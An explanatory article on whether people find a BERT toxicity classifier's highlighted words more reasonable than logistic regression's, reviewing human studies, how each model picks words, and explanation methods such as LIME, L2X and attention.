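# Do people find a neural toxicity model's highlighted words more reasonable than logistic regression's? Human studies of explanation quality

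## Toxicity classifiers and why people want to see their reasons

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment rude, disrespectful or abusive. Platforms use these scores to delete comments or to choose which ones a human moderator should check. A score alone doesn't explain why a comment was flagged, which makes it hard for the moderator to check or the commenter to dispute, so some systems also highlight the words that led to the score. In "You're an idiot", the highlighted word would normally be "idiot".

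Different kinds of model produce different highlights. Logistic regression gives each word or word pair a fixed weight, adds up the weights, and turns the sum into a probability. The words with the largest weights can serve directly as the highlight. In a neural network such as the language model BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it. Researchers have long treated logistic regression as understandable and neural networks as opaque.

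In *ToxCCIn*, Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to choose between the words highlighted by BERT and those highlighted by logistic regression. They picked BERT's more than twice as often. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) showed people highlights while they judged whether comments were toxic, and found no significant gain in accuracy.

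### Where the score comes from

Developers ask people to judge toxicity because no instrument measures it. The usual definition comes from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which defines it as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Several raters read each comment, and its label is the share who call it toxic, such as 0.3 if three out of ten do. Developers then train a model to predict these labels from the text.

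They could also label the same comment non-toxic by majority vote. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) tried both on Wikipedia comments that raters had judged for personal attacks. A model trained on shares predicts the fraction of raters who would see an attack, while one trained on majority votes predicts the probability that most of them would. Training on shares worked better for every model they tried, even for predicting the majority's verdict. For a logistic regression on words, the chance that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless comment rose from 94.6% to 95.6%.

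So a score of 0.6 means, roughly, that six readers in ten would object, not that the comment is 60% as nasty as the worst ones. Raters also disagree a good deal. Wulczyn and colleagues measured their agreement at 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Anyone judging a highlight is therefore judging the reason for a verdict that some reasonable people would reject.

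### The comments behind the studies

Most of the comments in Xiang and colleagues' study come from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for news sites. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, the archive covers about 50 English-language sites from 2015 to 2017, when the service closed and released its comments to researchers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then had raters label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Borkan and colleagues counted 1,804,875 comments, 8% of them toxic. Xiang and colleagues count a comment as toxic if it scores at least 0.5, meaning that at least half of its raters called it toxic. "We need to tax the clueless, irresponsible idiots" scores 0.898. "Don't take the bait of the troll. It's what they want" scores 0.167, although "troll" is often an insult.

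The Toxic Spans dataset also records which words make a comment toxic. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, took comments from Civil Comments that raters had already judged toxic and asked new raters to mark the parts responsible. Between two and seven people worked on each comment, and a stretch of text counts as toxic if most of them marked it. The dataset contains 10,629 comments with these human rationales, the words a person marks as the reason for a label. Most of the marked stretches are single words, and "stupid" and "idiot" appear hundreds of times. But some comments have nothing marked, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on highlights. One of them contains the line "liberalism is what smart looks like to stupid people", which insults many people, although the majority of raters didn't hold any particular word responsible.

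OLID, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset, contains 14,100 tweets, 4,640 of them labelled offensive. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, gathered the tweets by searching for phrases such as "she is" and "gun control". Two annotators labelled each tweet and a third broke ties, so OLID gives a yes or no for each tweet rather than the share of raters who found it offensive. It also defines offensive language more broadly, counting any profanity, and 551 of the offensive tweets are swearing aimed at nobody. A reader who doesn't find such a tweet toxic may not see what a highlight in it is meant to justify. Xiang and colleagues drew on OLID's test set of 860 tweets, of which 240 are offensive.

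Carton and colleagues worked instead with comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Their source has roughly 100,000 comments, each rated by at least ten people on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to toxic or not. About 90% of the comments score below 0.5. Abuse is even rarer on Wikipedia as a whole. Wulczyn and colleagues, who built the collection, found personal attacks in only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, 16.9% of which contained attacks.

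### Who wants a reason

Users whose comments are removed have the most obvious reason to want an explanation. Xiang and colleagues point out that platforms often let users appeal to a human. But it is hard to appeal against a decision without knowing what prompted it, and many users get no explanation at all. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explain the Flag* that this leaves people unable to contest a removal and makes moderation look arbitrary or biased.

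Moderators want reasons because they are short of time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues expect highlights to help moderators quickly find the objectionable part of a long post, and then approve or overrule the classifier. That decision matters at least as much as finding the passage quickly, because a highlight that only helps moderators agree with the classifier faster will also make them approve its mistakes faster.

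Developers want the reasons for a different purpose, to find out what their model has picked up by accident. Online abuse often targets gay people, so the word "gay" appears in many toxic comments, and a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Borkan and colleagues measured this in Perspective, the classifier that Jigsaw offers to websites, using simple sentences that were either plainly toxic or plainly harmless. The first version scored a toxic sentence from the rest of the test set above a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. After Jigsaw added training data to correct the problem, a later version ranked 91% of such pairs correctly. Showing this took a test set of 77,000 sentences. A highlight on the word "gay" could reveal the same fault in a single comment, provided that the highlight shows what the model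 really used.

People usually see just coloured text on the screen. In one comment from the Toxic Spans data, "Time to give the opposition weapons and overthrow this jerk", the raters highlighted "jerk" but not the call to overthrow someone by force. Carton and colleagues coloured whole phrases in one version of their display and isolated keywords in another. Xiang and colleagues gave their annotators the three highest-scoring words from each model.

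### Why logistic regression has the better reputation

The argument for logistic regression is that each word has a weight anyone can look up, and the weights add up to the decision. If "idiot" has a large positive weight, it pushes every comment that contains it towards "toxic" by the same amount. BERT has no single weight for "idiot", because its output comes from many layers of calculation in which the words modify one another. Xiang and colleagues start from this contrast, describing logistic regression as a model that assigns its scores transparently.

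Developers accept the opacity of neural models because they are often more accurate, though how much more varies. On OLID, Zampieri and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.80 from a neural network and 0.69 from a support vector machine, a close relative of logistic regression, trained on single words. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and weights both classes equally. The difference was much smaller when Wulczyn and colleagues tested models on attacks in Wikipedia comments. They let both models use short runs of characters, which cope better with misspelled insults. Given pairs of one attack and one harmless comment, logistic regression scored the attack higher in 96.2% of pairs and a small neural network in 96.6%. With a gap that small, a real advantage in transparency would be enough reason to choose the more transparent model.

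### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Whether the advantage is real depends on what "interpretable" means, and people use the word for at least three things.

One meaning is plausibility, or how reasonable a highlight looks to people as a justification for the decision. In the comment about taxing idiots, most readers will accept a highlight on "idiots" but not one on "tax". Xiang and colleagues adopt this meaning, calling a model interpretable if it can pick out words which "humans would consider a reasonable justification for the model's decision". Their definition doesn't require those words to have influenced the decision, so a list of insults with no connection to the classifier would do quite well by this standard.

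Faithfulness is how accurately a highlight reflects what the model used. A highlight can seem reasonable without being faithful. In the keyword condition of Carton and colleagues' experiment, a neural network predicted toxicity, but a separate logistic regression chose the coloured words. A participant who saw "morons" in colour next to the prediction would probably have found it sensible, even though it came from a different model. The researchers acknowledged that the keywords need not match the prediction; they wanted to find out whether a crude method would serve people as well as an elaborate one.

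Simulatability is how well a person can work out what the model will output for a given comment. Xiang and colleagues found a good test of it among their own model's errors. Their BERT model wrongly called this comment toxic: "I have never seen a suspect identified as a 'brown' man." The score was 0.527, and the top word was "brown". The researchers then replaced only the word "suspect". The score for "brown" fell to 0.334 with "girl" and 0.141 with "mom", but rose to 0.717 with "prisoner" and 0.972 with "scammer". "Brown" was the top word every time. Someone who saw only the highlight could not have guessed that the verdict depended on a different word. In a logistic regression on single words, the same swap would change the sum by the difference between two fixed weights, and "brown" would contribute the same amount as before.

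The traditional case for logistic regression is mostly about faithfulness, since the weights are the calculation. It partly extends to simulatability, because a patient reader could do the sum, although a real model has thousands of weights. It has very little to do with plausibility. A large weight on "gay" may accurately explain why the model flagged a comment and still be a terrible justification for flagging it. So if annotators prefer BERT's words, that weakens the claim that logistic regression gives people good explanations, but it has little effect on the claim that people can inspect how the model works.

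### Language models that write out their reasons

Since these studies, large language models have taken on more moderation work. Help Net Security, in *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026), described a survey by Google researchers of how these models label training data, detect abuse, support review and appeals, and audit the results. The Decoder, in *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, relayed a Financial Times report that Meta had shifted about half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and wanted to pass 90% for some kinds of content. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and cites lower demand for a standalone tool. The Oversight Board, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), has announced research towards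 guidance for companies that are adopting language models for moderation.

A language model can explain its decisions in sentences, which may well be much more plausible than highlighted words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a platform's written policy and a post, and returns a decision with the reasoning behind it. Liartis and colleagues combined language models with lists of derogatory terms and had 18 annotators rate the written explanations out of five. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the content of the explanations averaged 4.24 in English and 3.35 in Greek, where the system flagged more harmless posts by mistake. The annotators rated how well each explanation captured why the text was hate speech, so these scores measure plausibility. Like highlighted words, a fluent explanation can still misreport what drove the model's decision.

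Older classifiers are still in use. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its policy-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run on everything a platform receives. In its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content to run through the slower model.

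## How logistic regression and neural models choose the words they highlight

A program that highlights words gives every word in the comment a number, then colours the words with the largest numbers. Two models can colour the same three words even if they calculate the comment's toxicity in very different ways. The example below follows both calculations for the comment "We need to tax the clueless, irresponsible idiots", which has three unflattering words of different strengths among ordinary words. All the weights and word scores in the example are invented.

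### Adding up fixed weights

During training, logistic regression learns one weight for every word in its vocabulary, plus a constant, the intercept. To score a new comment, the program sets $x_i$ to 1 if word $i$ occurs in it and to 0 if it doesn't (some versions count occurrences instead). It multiplies each $x_i$ by the word's weight $w_i$, adds up the products and adds the intercept $b$. The total can be any number, positive or negative, so the last step, as Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), is to squeeze it between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

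$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i x_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, the usual threshold for "toxic".

A word's contribution is $w_i x_i$, which is its weight if it is in the comment and zero if it isn't. Suppose the intercept is −1.5 and the weights are 2.1 for "idiots", 1.2 for "clueless", 0.4 for "irresponsible", 0.3 for "tax", −0.2 for "need" and zero for every other word. For a comment containing all five words, the total is 2.3, which gives a probability of 0.91. To highlight three words, the program sorts the contributions and takes the largest three, which are "idiots", "clueless" and "irresponsible". A four-word highlight would also include "tax".

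Without "idiots", the total falls to 0.2 and the probability to 0.55, so the model would still classify the comment as toxic, but barely. In a comment where the rest already adds up to 4, "idiots" raises the probability only from 0.98 to 0.998. But the total is the logarithm of the odds, so the 2.1 that "idiots" adds always multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about eight.

The model's output includes an intercept that belongs to no word. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, divided it equally among the words present so that the word scores would add up to the output. This equal split doesn't change the words' ranking.

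Three words summarize this example reasonably well, since removing them lowers the probability to 0.20. But a long comment can reach a large total with forty words that contribute 0.1 each, and highlighting only the top three would then leave out nearly everything that mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes this point against linear models in general, arguing that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can inspect every weight.

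The highlighted words also depend on the rule for picking them. In *Trust in automated decision making*, Papenmeier (2019) built a logistic regression for offensive tweets and deliberately weakened it by replacing every weight with +1 or −1, which lowered its accuracy to 76%. Because all words then counted equally, none ranked highest, so Papenmeier highlighted four chosen at random from those that supported the predicted label. Each highlighted word did contribute to the prediction, but participants couldn't tell that some unhighlighted words had contributed just as much.

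### What training does to the weights

Xiang and colleagues compared BERT with a logistic regression that used single words and pairs of neighbouring words, reduced words to their dictionary forms, and penalised large weights. Each of these choices affects which words the regression highlights.

Word pairs give the model a little context. The pair "not stupid" can have a negative weight that cancels some of the positive weight on "stupid". This works only for adjacent words, so "not at all stupid" gets no such correction. Pairs also can't capture how BERT's score for "brown" rose and fell with the noun in the sentence about a suspect and a "brown" man, because the two words are too far apart. Pairs make highlighting harder, too. If the pair "irresponsible idiot" has a weight of 0.6, a program that highlights single words has to give the 0.6 to one of them or split it, and the choice can change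 which words reach the top three.

Lemmatisation replaces a word with its dictionary form, so that "idiots" and "idiot" share a weight. This gives the model more examples to learn from. In the human-marked toxic spans, "idiot" appears 572 times and "idiots" 378 times. The drawback is that the model misses disguised insults. Xiang and colleagues mention users who write "I.d.i.o.t.s" to get past a filter, and a linear model has no weight for a form that wasn't in its training data. It can miss ordinary words for the same reason. Arras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to sort newsgroup posts by topic, and it ignored "weightlessness" in a post about space because the word wasn't in the training data.

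The penalty is L2 regularisation. Training normally looks for the weights that best fit the labels, and L2 adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This shrinks all weights, especially those of rare words, because few examples counteract the penalty. L2 also spreads weight across features that occur together. If "clueless" and "idiots" always appeared in the same comments, a weight of 2 on one of them would give a sum of squares of 4, while a weight of 1 on each would give the same predictions with a sum of only 2. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the penalty is why logistic regression's word scores looked more neutral than BERT's.

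Correlated words make a model's weights less stable when the penalty is weak. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* illustrates this with a model of wages, where age and years of experience rise together. Older workers earn more in the raw data, yet the model gives age a negative weight and experience a positive one. When the developers refitted the model on different parts of the data, the signs sometimes swapped. Each weight describes the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, and the data include few people whose age and experience diverge enough to separate the two effects. Once the developers removed age, the weight on experience became much steadier.

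A toxicity model can do the same with two insults that often occur together, giving one a large weight and the other almost none. The highlight would then show "idiots" and skip "clueless", although readers object to both. The weights are still faithful, because they are exactly what the model used, and they mislead only people who read them as a measure of how offensive each word is.

A linear model can also give large weights to words with no sensible link to the label. In the newsgroup experiment, Arras and colleagues found the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho" among the linear model's thirty strongest words for space. "Nicho" appeared in nine training posts, all of them about space. "She" was on the list for medicine because one post used it 18 times, and that model's $x_i$ grew with the number of occurrences. Their best neural network was only slightly more accurate (80.2% against 80.1%),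 but its top words for space included "spacecraft", "orbit" and "NASA".

### Taking the highest word score

Xiang and colleagues built their neural model on the assumption that "a post is at least as toxic as its most toxic span". An ordinary BERT classifier labels a text using the vector, or list of numbers, that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of the text, so it doesn't score individual words. Xiang and colleagues changed this final step so that the model scores every word as part of classifying the text.

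First, BERT splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector $h_i$ for each one. The vector for "idiots" already reflects the rest of the sentence, because BERT's layers mix information between tokens. Next, a linear layer multiplies every vector by the same set of learned weights $W$, which gives each token a single score, $s_i = h_i \cdot W$. The score of the whole post is then the highest of the token scores:

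$$\tilde{s} = \max(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

This last step is max pooling. If "idiots" scores 0.97, "clueless" 0.81, "irresponsible" 0.40 and the other tokens close to 0, the post scores 0.97. The program explains the result by highlighting the three words with the highest scores, so the explanation uses numbers the model already computed to score the post.

The model learns from two kinds of label at once. One is whether the post is toxic, and the other is which words people marked as toxic in it. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

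$$L = \lambda L_{\text{post}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{span}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

where both parts are squared errors. $L_{\text{post}}$ compares the highest token score with the label of the post, and $L_{\text{span}}$ compares every token's score with 1 if people marked the token and 0 if they didn't. Many training posts have no marked words, and for those Xiang and colleagues used only the first part.

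Suppose raters marked "clueless" and "idiots" in the example. The post is toxic and scores 0.97, so its squared error is only 0.0009. Over the eight words, the average squared error is about 0.025, and most of it comes from "irresponsible", which scores 0.40 and should score 0. The model has almost nothing left to learn from the post label, but the raters' marks still train it to lower its score for "irresponsible" and raise its score for "clueless".

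With the post label alone, the model would get much less training on the second and third highlighted words, because max pooling sends the label's correction only to the highest-scoring token. Arras and colleagues, whose own network also used max pooling, describe this rule as "winner-take-all". If "idiots" already scores 0.97, the post label does not directly train the model to score "clueless" high as well. The model learns to find the other insults from the human marks, and the highlight shows three words even though only one sets the score.

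Logistic regression was trained only on the labels of whole posts, whereas BERT was trained on thousands of examples of the words people mark. Annotators' preference for BERT's highlighted words as explanations therefore partly reflects this extra training. A fairer test of linear against neural models would train both on the marked words, or neither.

The extra training also improved classification. On the test posts from Civil Comments, Xiang and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 0.891 for BERT with the extra training, 0.813 for ordinary BERT and 0.826 for logistic regression. A BERT trained only on the marked words, without labels for whole posts, still reached 0.814 when each post was classified by its highest token score.

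Scoring pieces of words can cause errors. BERT gave a score of 0.979 to "nt", the last two letters of "magnificient", a misspelling of "magnificent" in a harmless comment about a politician. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate "nt" with "ignorant" and "arrogant". But scoring pieces can also help, because a piece may stay intact when someone alters the rest of an insult to get it past a filter.

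The basic assumption also fails for some comments. Sarcasm may contain no toxic word, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their model then has little to highlight. The model also missed "I'm beginning to think the left lacks the mental capacity to reason", where the insult is spread across the whole clause.

### One highlight, two calculations

Both models highlight the same three words in the example: "idiots", "clueless" and "irresponsible". The table shows each model's verdict after one of these words is removed. For the max-pooling model, the table assumes that the remaining tokens keep their scores.

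| Word removed | Its contribution in logistic regression | Probability without it (was 0.91) | Its score in max pooling | Post score without it (was 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| clueless | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| irresponsible | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

In logistic regression, the three words are the largest terms in a sum, and removing any of them lowers the score. With max pooling, "idiots" alone determines the score. "Clueless" would determine it only if "idiots" were removed, and "irresponsible" only if both were removed. A moderator can't tell from the coloured text which of these situations applies.

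The last column depends on a strong assumption, though. BERT computes each token's vector from the whole comment, so removing "clueless" might well change the score of "idiots". Xiang and colleagues saw this when they removed "never" from the sentence about a suspect and a "brown" man. The sentence's score rose from 0.527 to 0.762, and "brown" was still the top word. So "never" had been lowering the sentence's score by changing the score of "brown", which readers couldn't tell from the top word alone.

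Logistic regression would make the effect of "never" easier to see, because it gives each word a fixed contribution that anyone can look up. The contribution of "never" would probably be small, but it would be the same in "I have never seen a suspect" as in "I have never met a bigger idiot", where "never" makes the insult worse. Max pooling lets a word's effect vary between sentences, but the highlight doesn't show how the other words influenced the selected one.

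### Masks that hide the rest of the comment

The human studies also include several neural models that produce highlights in other ways. In the model that Carton, Mei and Resnick trained for *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018), a recurrent network, which reads text one word after another, marks each word 1 or 0. These marks are the mask, and the words marked 1 are the highlight. A second recurrent network then predicts how likely people are to see a personal attack, using only the highlighted words.

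The loss for the first network has four parts. Three of them increase the loss when the prediction is wrong, when the mask keeps many words, and when the mask switches on and off often. The third favours whole phrases over scattered words. With these three parts alone, if a comment contains two insults and one is enough for the right prediction, the mask with the lowest loss drops the other. A user who received that explanation might conclude that the omitted insult was acceptable.

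The fourth part deals with this by adding an adversary, a third network trained to predict the label from the words outside the mask. The loss grows as the adversary's predictions improve, so the first network can reduce it by moving every insult into the mask. The adversary could also predict the label from the gaps, since a gap suggests that a toxic word was removed. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues swapped the masks of about half the comments in each training batch with those of other comments.

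Carton and colleagues also chose what the model should predict when the mask is empty. An untrained network starts at about 0.5, but they set the value to 0.05, reasoning that a comment with no visible attack is probably harmless. The model can then leave a harmless comment unhighlighted, whereas a program that always highlights the top three words would highlight three even in "Thanks for your help".

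In Wikipedia comments where students had marked words, 62% of the words highlighted using logistic regression weights were ones the students had marked, but these covered only 12% of all the marked words. For the masks, the figures were 48% and 58%. The students usually marked phrases, while the weights picked out isolated insults, so the length of the highlights explains some of the difference. The adversary helped less than one might expect, because the version without it, which should have needed to highlight only one insult, already covered 49% of the marked words.

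Carton and colleagues used this neural model in their 2020 experiment. Participants in two of the six conditions saw the full mask, one group with the model's prediction and the other without it. For a "partial" highlight, the researchers kept only the phrase that gave the most accurate prediction on its own.

### A second network that picks the words

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method for explaining an existing classifier. L2X trains a separate selector network to choose a fixed number of words, $k$, that reveal as much as possible about the classifier's output. It measures this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If seeing "idiots" makes it almost certain that the classifier will label a comment toxic, the word carries a lot of information about the output.

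Checking every possible set of words would take far too long. A film review of 231 words, the average length in Chen and colleagues' data, contains roughly $10^{17}$ different sets of ten. They therefore train another network alongside the selector. This network receives only the chosen words and learns to predict the classifier's output for the full text, while the selector learns to choose words that make this prediction easier. During training, the selector can partly include a word, because ordinary training methods can't adjust a yes-or-no choice. After training, the selector gives every word in a new text a weight in a single pass, and the $k$ words with the largest weights become the highlight.

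*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the helper as a surrogate for the original classifier and shows that the link to mutual information holds only if the surrogate has learned the right probabilities for partial texts. If it hasn't, the selector may pick words that help the surrogate more than they explain the classifier. The weights have no sign, so a highlighted word may be evidence for or against the classifier's prediction. Papenmeier used L2X to highlight four words per tweet for a neural classifier with 97% accuracy, alongside the weakened logistic regression.

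### Attention weights

Many neural networks contain an attention mechanism, which decides how much each word's vector counts when the network combines them. It computes a number $e_i$ for each word and turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{e_i}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}$$

Numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Colouring the words with the largest weights is easy because the network has already computed them. But the weights must add up to 1 even in a harmless comment, and a large weight doesn't show whether the word made the network more or less likely to label the comment "toxic".

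Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often differed from other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights inside trained classifiers to see how the predictions changed. They concluded that attention gives some indication of what matters, but a noisy and unreliable one. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, reviewed the debate, including Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation in every case.

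The most basic problem with attention, which max pooling shares, is that the vector for "idiots" may already contain information from "clueless" and the rest of the sentence by the time attention weighs it. A large weight on that vector is therefore not necessarily a large weight on the word. Xiang and colleagues mention the debate about attention as one reason they chose logistic regression, rather than an attention model, to compare with their BERT model.

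Bastings and Filippova recommend saliency methods, which trace each word's influence through the whole network. One of these methods measures how fast the output changes as the word's vector changes, then multiplies that rate by the vector. It gives exactly $w_i x_i$ when applied to a logistic regression's total before the sigmoid. The linear model's contributions are therefore a special case of this method, although a neural network's scores don't have to add up to its output.

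### Fitting a small linear model around one comment

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a neural network's score for a single comment with a linear model made for that comment. It creates many copies of the comment with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. LIME limits the number of words in the explanation to keep it short, and highlights those with the largest weights. It needs only the classifier's output, so it works for any classifier.

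Because the copies are random, two runs on the same comment can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this, since distant copies count for less. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Using more copies reduces the variation but takes longer, because the classifier has to score each one.

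More copies can't help if the classifier doesn't behave like a sum. In the max-pooling model, suppose "idiots" scores 0.97, "clueless" 0.81 and "irresponsible" 0.40 whichever words are missing, and every other word scores 0. A linear model fitted to all eight combinations of the three insults being present or absent, counted equally, gives "idiots" a weight of about 0.47, "clueless" 0.31 and "irresponsible" 0.10. Counting the nearest copies more heavily would shrink the weight for "clueless", because removing that word alone changes nothing. The ranking is right and the highlight would look sensible, but someone who read the weights as parts of a sum would credit "clueless" with a good share of a score that came entirely from "idiots".

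## The study that asked annotators to choose between BERT and logistic regression

The annotators in Xiang and colleagues' study clearly preferred the words BERT highlighted to those highlighted by logistic regression. But only BERT had learned from words that people marked as toxic, so it is harder to tell why the annotators preferred its words.

### Three words from each model

Xiang and colleagues took 400 toxic comments from their Civil Comments test data and 237 of the 240 offensive tweets in OLID's test set. For each text, they picked each model's three highest-scoring words. Annotators decided whether the text was toxic and which model had the better explanation, with the option of preferring neither. There were apparently two annotators, since the researchers don't give a number but write of "both of the annotators".

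To keep annotators from recognising the models, the researchers hid the models' names and order and converted the highlighted words to a common form. Logistic regression works on dictionary forms, so without this conversion an annotator might have noticed that one model always gave "idiot" where the comment had "idiots".

They were less careful in choosing the neural model. They had also trained ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, in the same way as BERT, and the two performed about equally well. They used BERT in the human study because its output looked better to them, but they had no second version of logistic regression to choose from. The effect is probably small, but it favours BERT on the quality the study measured.

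The sample contained only comments labelled toxic, whether or not the models flagged them. Logistic regression had the highest precision and the lowest recall of the baseline models, which means that it rarely flagged harmless comments but missed many toxic ones. Some of its highlights therefore presumably came from comments it would not have flagged. Annotators can still judge whether those words explain why a comment is toxic, but the words can't justify a decision that the model never made. Without comments labelled harmless, the annotators also couldn't compare the models on false alarms, where BERT's main highlight might have been the "nt" of "magnificient".

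### BERT's lead on comments and tweets

Xiang and colleagues kept only the texts on which the annotators agreed, 78% of the total, and then dropped 22 texts that both annotators considered non-toxic. The table gives the results for the rest. The last row excludes ties and is recalculated from the paper's percentages.

| Annotators' choice | Civil Comments | OLID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.4% | 41.6% | 53.7% |
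| Logistic regression | 26.5% | 18.8% | 24.0% |
| No preference | 14.2% | 39.6% | 22.3% |
| BERT's share of decided pairs | 69% | 69% | 69% |

When the annotators chose one of the two models, they chose BERT about 69% of the time on both datasets. BERT's overall share was lower on the tweets (41.6%) than on the comments (59.4%) because the annotators more often had no preference on the tweets.

One plausible reason is that OLID counts profanity as offensive even when it is aimed at nobody, so if a tweet's only objectionable word is a common swear word, both models should find it. Short texts would also make the highlights similar, since two sets of three words from a six-word tweet will often overlap. A "no preference" answer doesn't show whether both highlights were good or both were bad, and Xiang and colleagues mention cases of each.

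### How many texts are behind the percentages

The paper reports its results as percentages without counts, but the counts must be close to these estimates. The annotators agreed on 78% of 637 texts, or about 497, and removing the 22 they judged non-toxic leaves about 475. The combined column of the table fits a mixture of roughly 68% comments and 32% tweets, or about 323 comments and 152 tweets. So about 81% of the comments remained after the exclusions, but only 64% of the tweets. Even if all 22 non-toxic texts were tweets, the annotators would still have agreed less often on tweets than on comments.

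On these figures, the annotators agreed on BERT for about 255 of the 637 texts (40%), on logistic regression for about 114 (18%), and on having no preference for about 106 (17%). They disagreed about another 140 (22%), and both considered the remaining 22 (3%) non-toxic. The headline figure of 53.7% is BERT's share after the researchers removed the disputed cases.

The disputed cases couldn't have reversed the result, though. When two annotators disagree about a text, at most one of them can have chosen logistic regression. Even if one did so every time and the other never chose BERT, BERT would still lead by about 510 votes to 368, counting each annotator's choice as a vote. BERT's 69% share of some 370 decided pairs is also unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of texts. Chance in the selection of annotators is harder to dismiss, because two people may share a taste in explanations.

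This reconstruction assumes that the 78% refers to the choice of explanation. The annotators answered two questions about each text, and Xiang and colleagues don't specify which answers they compared. If they compared the choices of explanation, 78% is good agreement, since two people choosing at random in the proportions of the table would agree about 40% of the time. If they compared the toxicity judgements, 78% is poor, because each annotator would have called about 86% of the texts toxic, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The remaining 475 texts would then also include some for which the annotators preferred different models, so the 40% would no longer be a count of agreed choices, though BERT would be ahead on either reading.

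### What each model got right

Xiang and colleagues explain the annotators' choices with a few examples, including the comment "redneck follower are doing all they can to make america white again". They argue that BERT uses the context to find the toxic part, while logistic regression picks words that are frequent in toxic comments even where their use is harmless, and so tends to pick out the names of groups of people. In this comment, it would presumably pick "white". One would expect this weakness from a model that gives a word the same weight in every context.

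Logistic regression did better on a comment that calls a man "a liar" and "a coward" and adds that "the clown is going down". It highlighted "coward" and "clown", both of which BERT scored as non-toxic. The researchers conclude that logistic regression gives more comprehensive explanations because it tends to highlight more of a comment. That can't be quite right for the human study, where both models highlighted exactly three words. It seems more likely that logistic regression's three words were all real insults, while BERT scored fewer than three words as toxic. BERT's training pushes every word's score towards 0 or 1, so after "liar", its other two highlights are whichever non-toxic words score slightly above the rest.

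Both models did badly on "wow you re un-smart", where the insult depends on a negation, and on "your constant ability at being an a-hole liar doesn't make you great", where the writer has disguised a word. Another of the researchers' explanations is that BERT benefits from reading words in pieces, because some pieces of a disguised word stay intact. The second example doesn't fit that explanation well, though it may well be right for other comments. The researchers don't count how often each pattern occurred, so BERT's use of context remains a reasonable guess about why the annotators preferred it.

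### Comparing the highlights with words people had marked

Xiang and colleagues also tested the highlights without asking anyone to choose. They took 8,000 test comments, half of them toxic ones from the Toxic Spans data and half with toxicity scores of 0.1 or less, in which they assumed there was nothing to mark. They then measured the overlap between each model's highlight and the human marks, character by character. If $S_A$ is the set of characters that the model highlights and $S_G$ the set that people marked, then

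$$P = \frac{|S_A \cap S_G|}{|S_A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|S_A \cap S_G|}{|S_G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's highlight that people also marked. Recall, $R$, is the share of the human marks that the model's highlight covers. The span F1 is high only if both are high, and the final score is its average over all comments. BERT scored 0.784 and logistic regression 0.120.

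The gap is so large partly because the researchers highlighted every word that pushed logistic regression's score towards "toxic", however small its weight. If people marked "clueless" and "idiots" (14 letters) in the earlier comment about taxing "clueless, irresponsible idiots", logistic regression with the same invented weights would also highlight "irresponsible" and "tax", making 30 letters in all. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 14/30 and its F1 only 0.64. If it highlighted just its two strongest words, the F1 would be 1.

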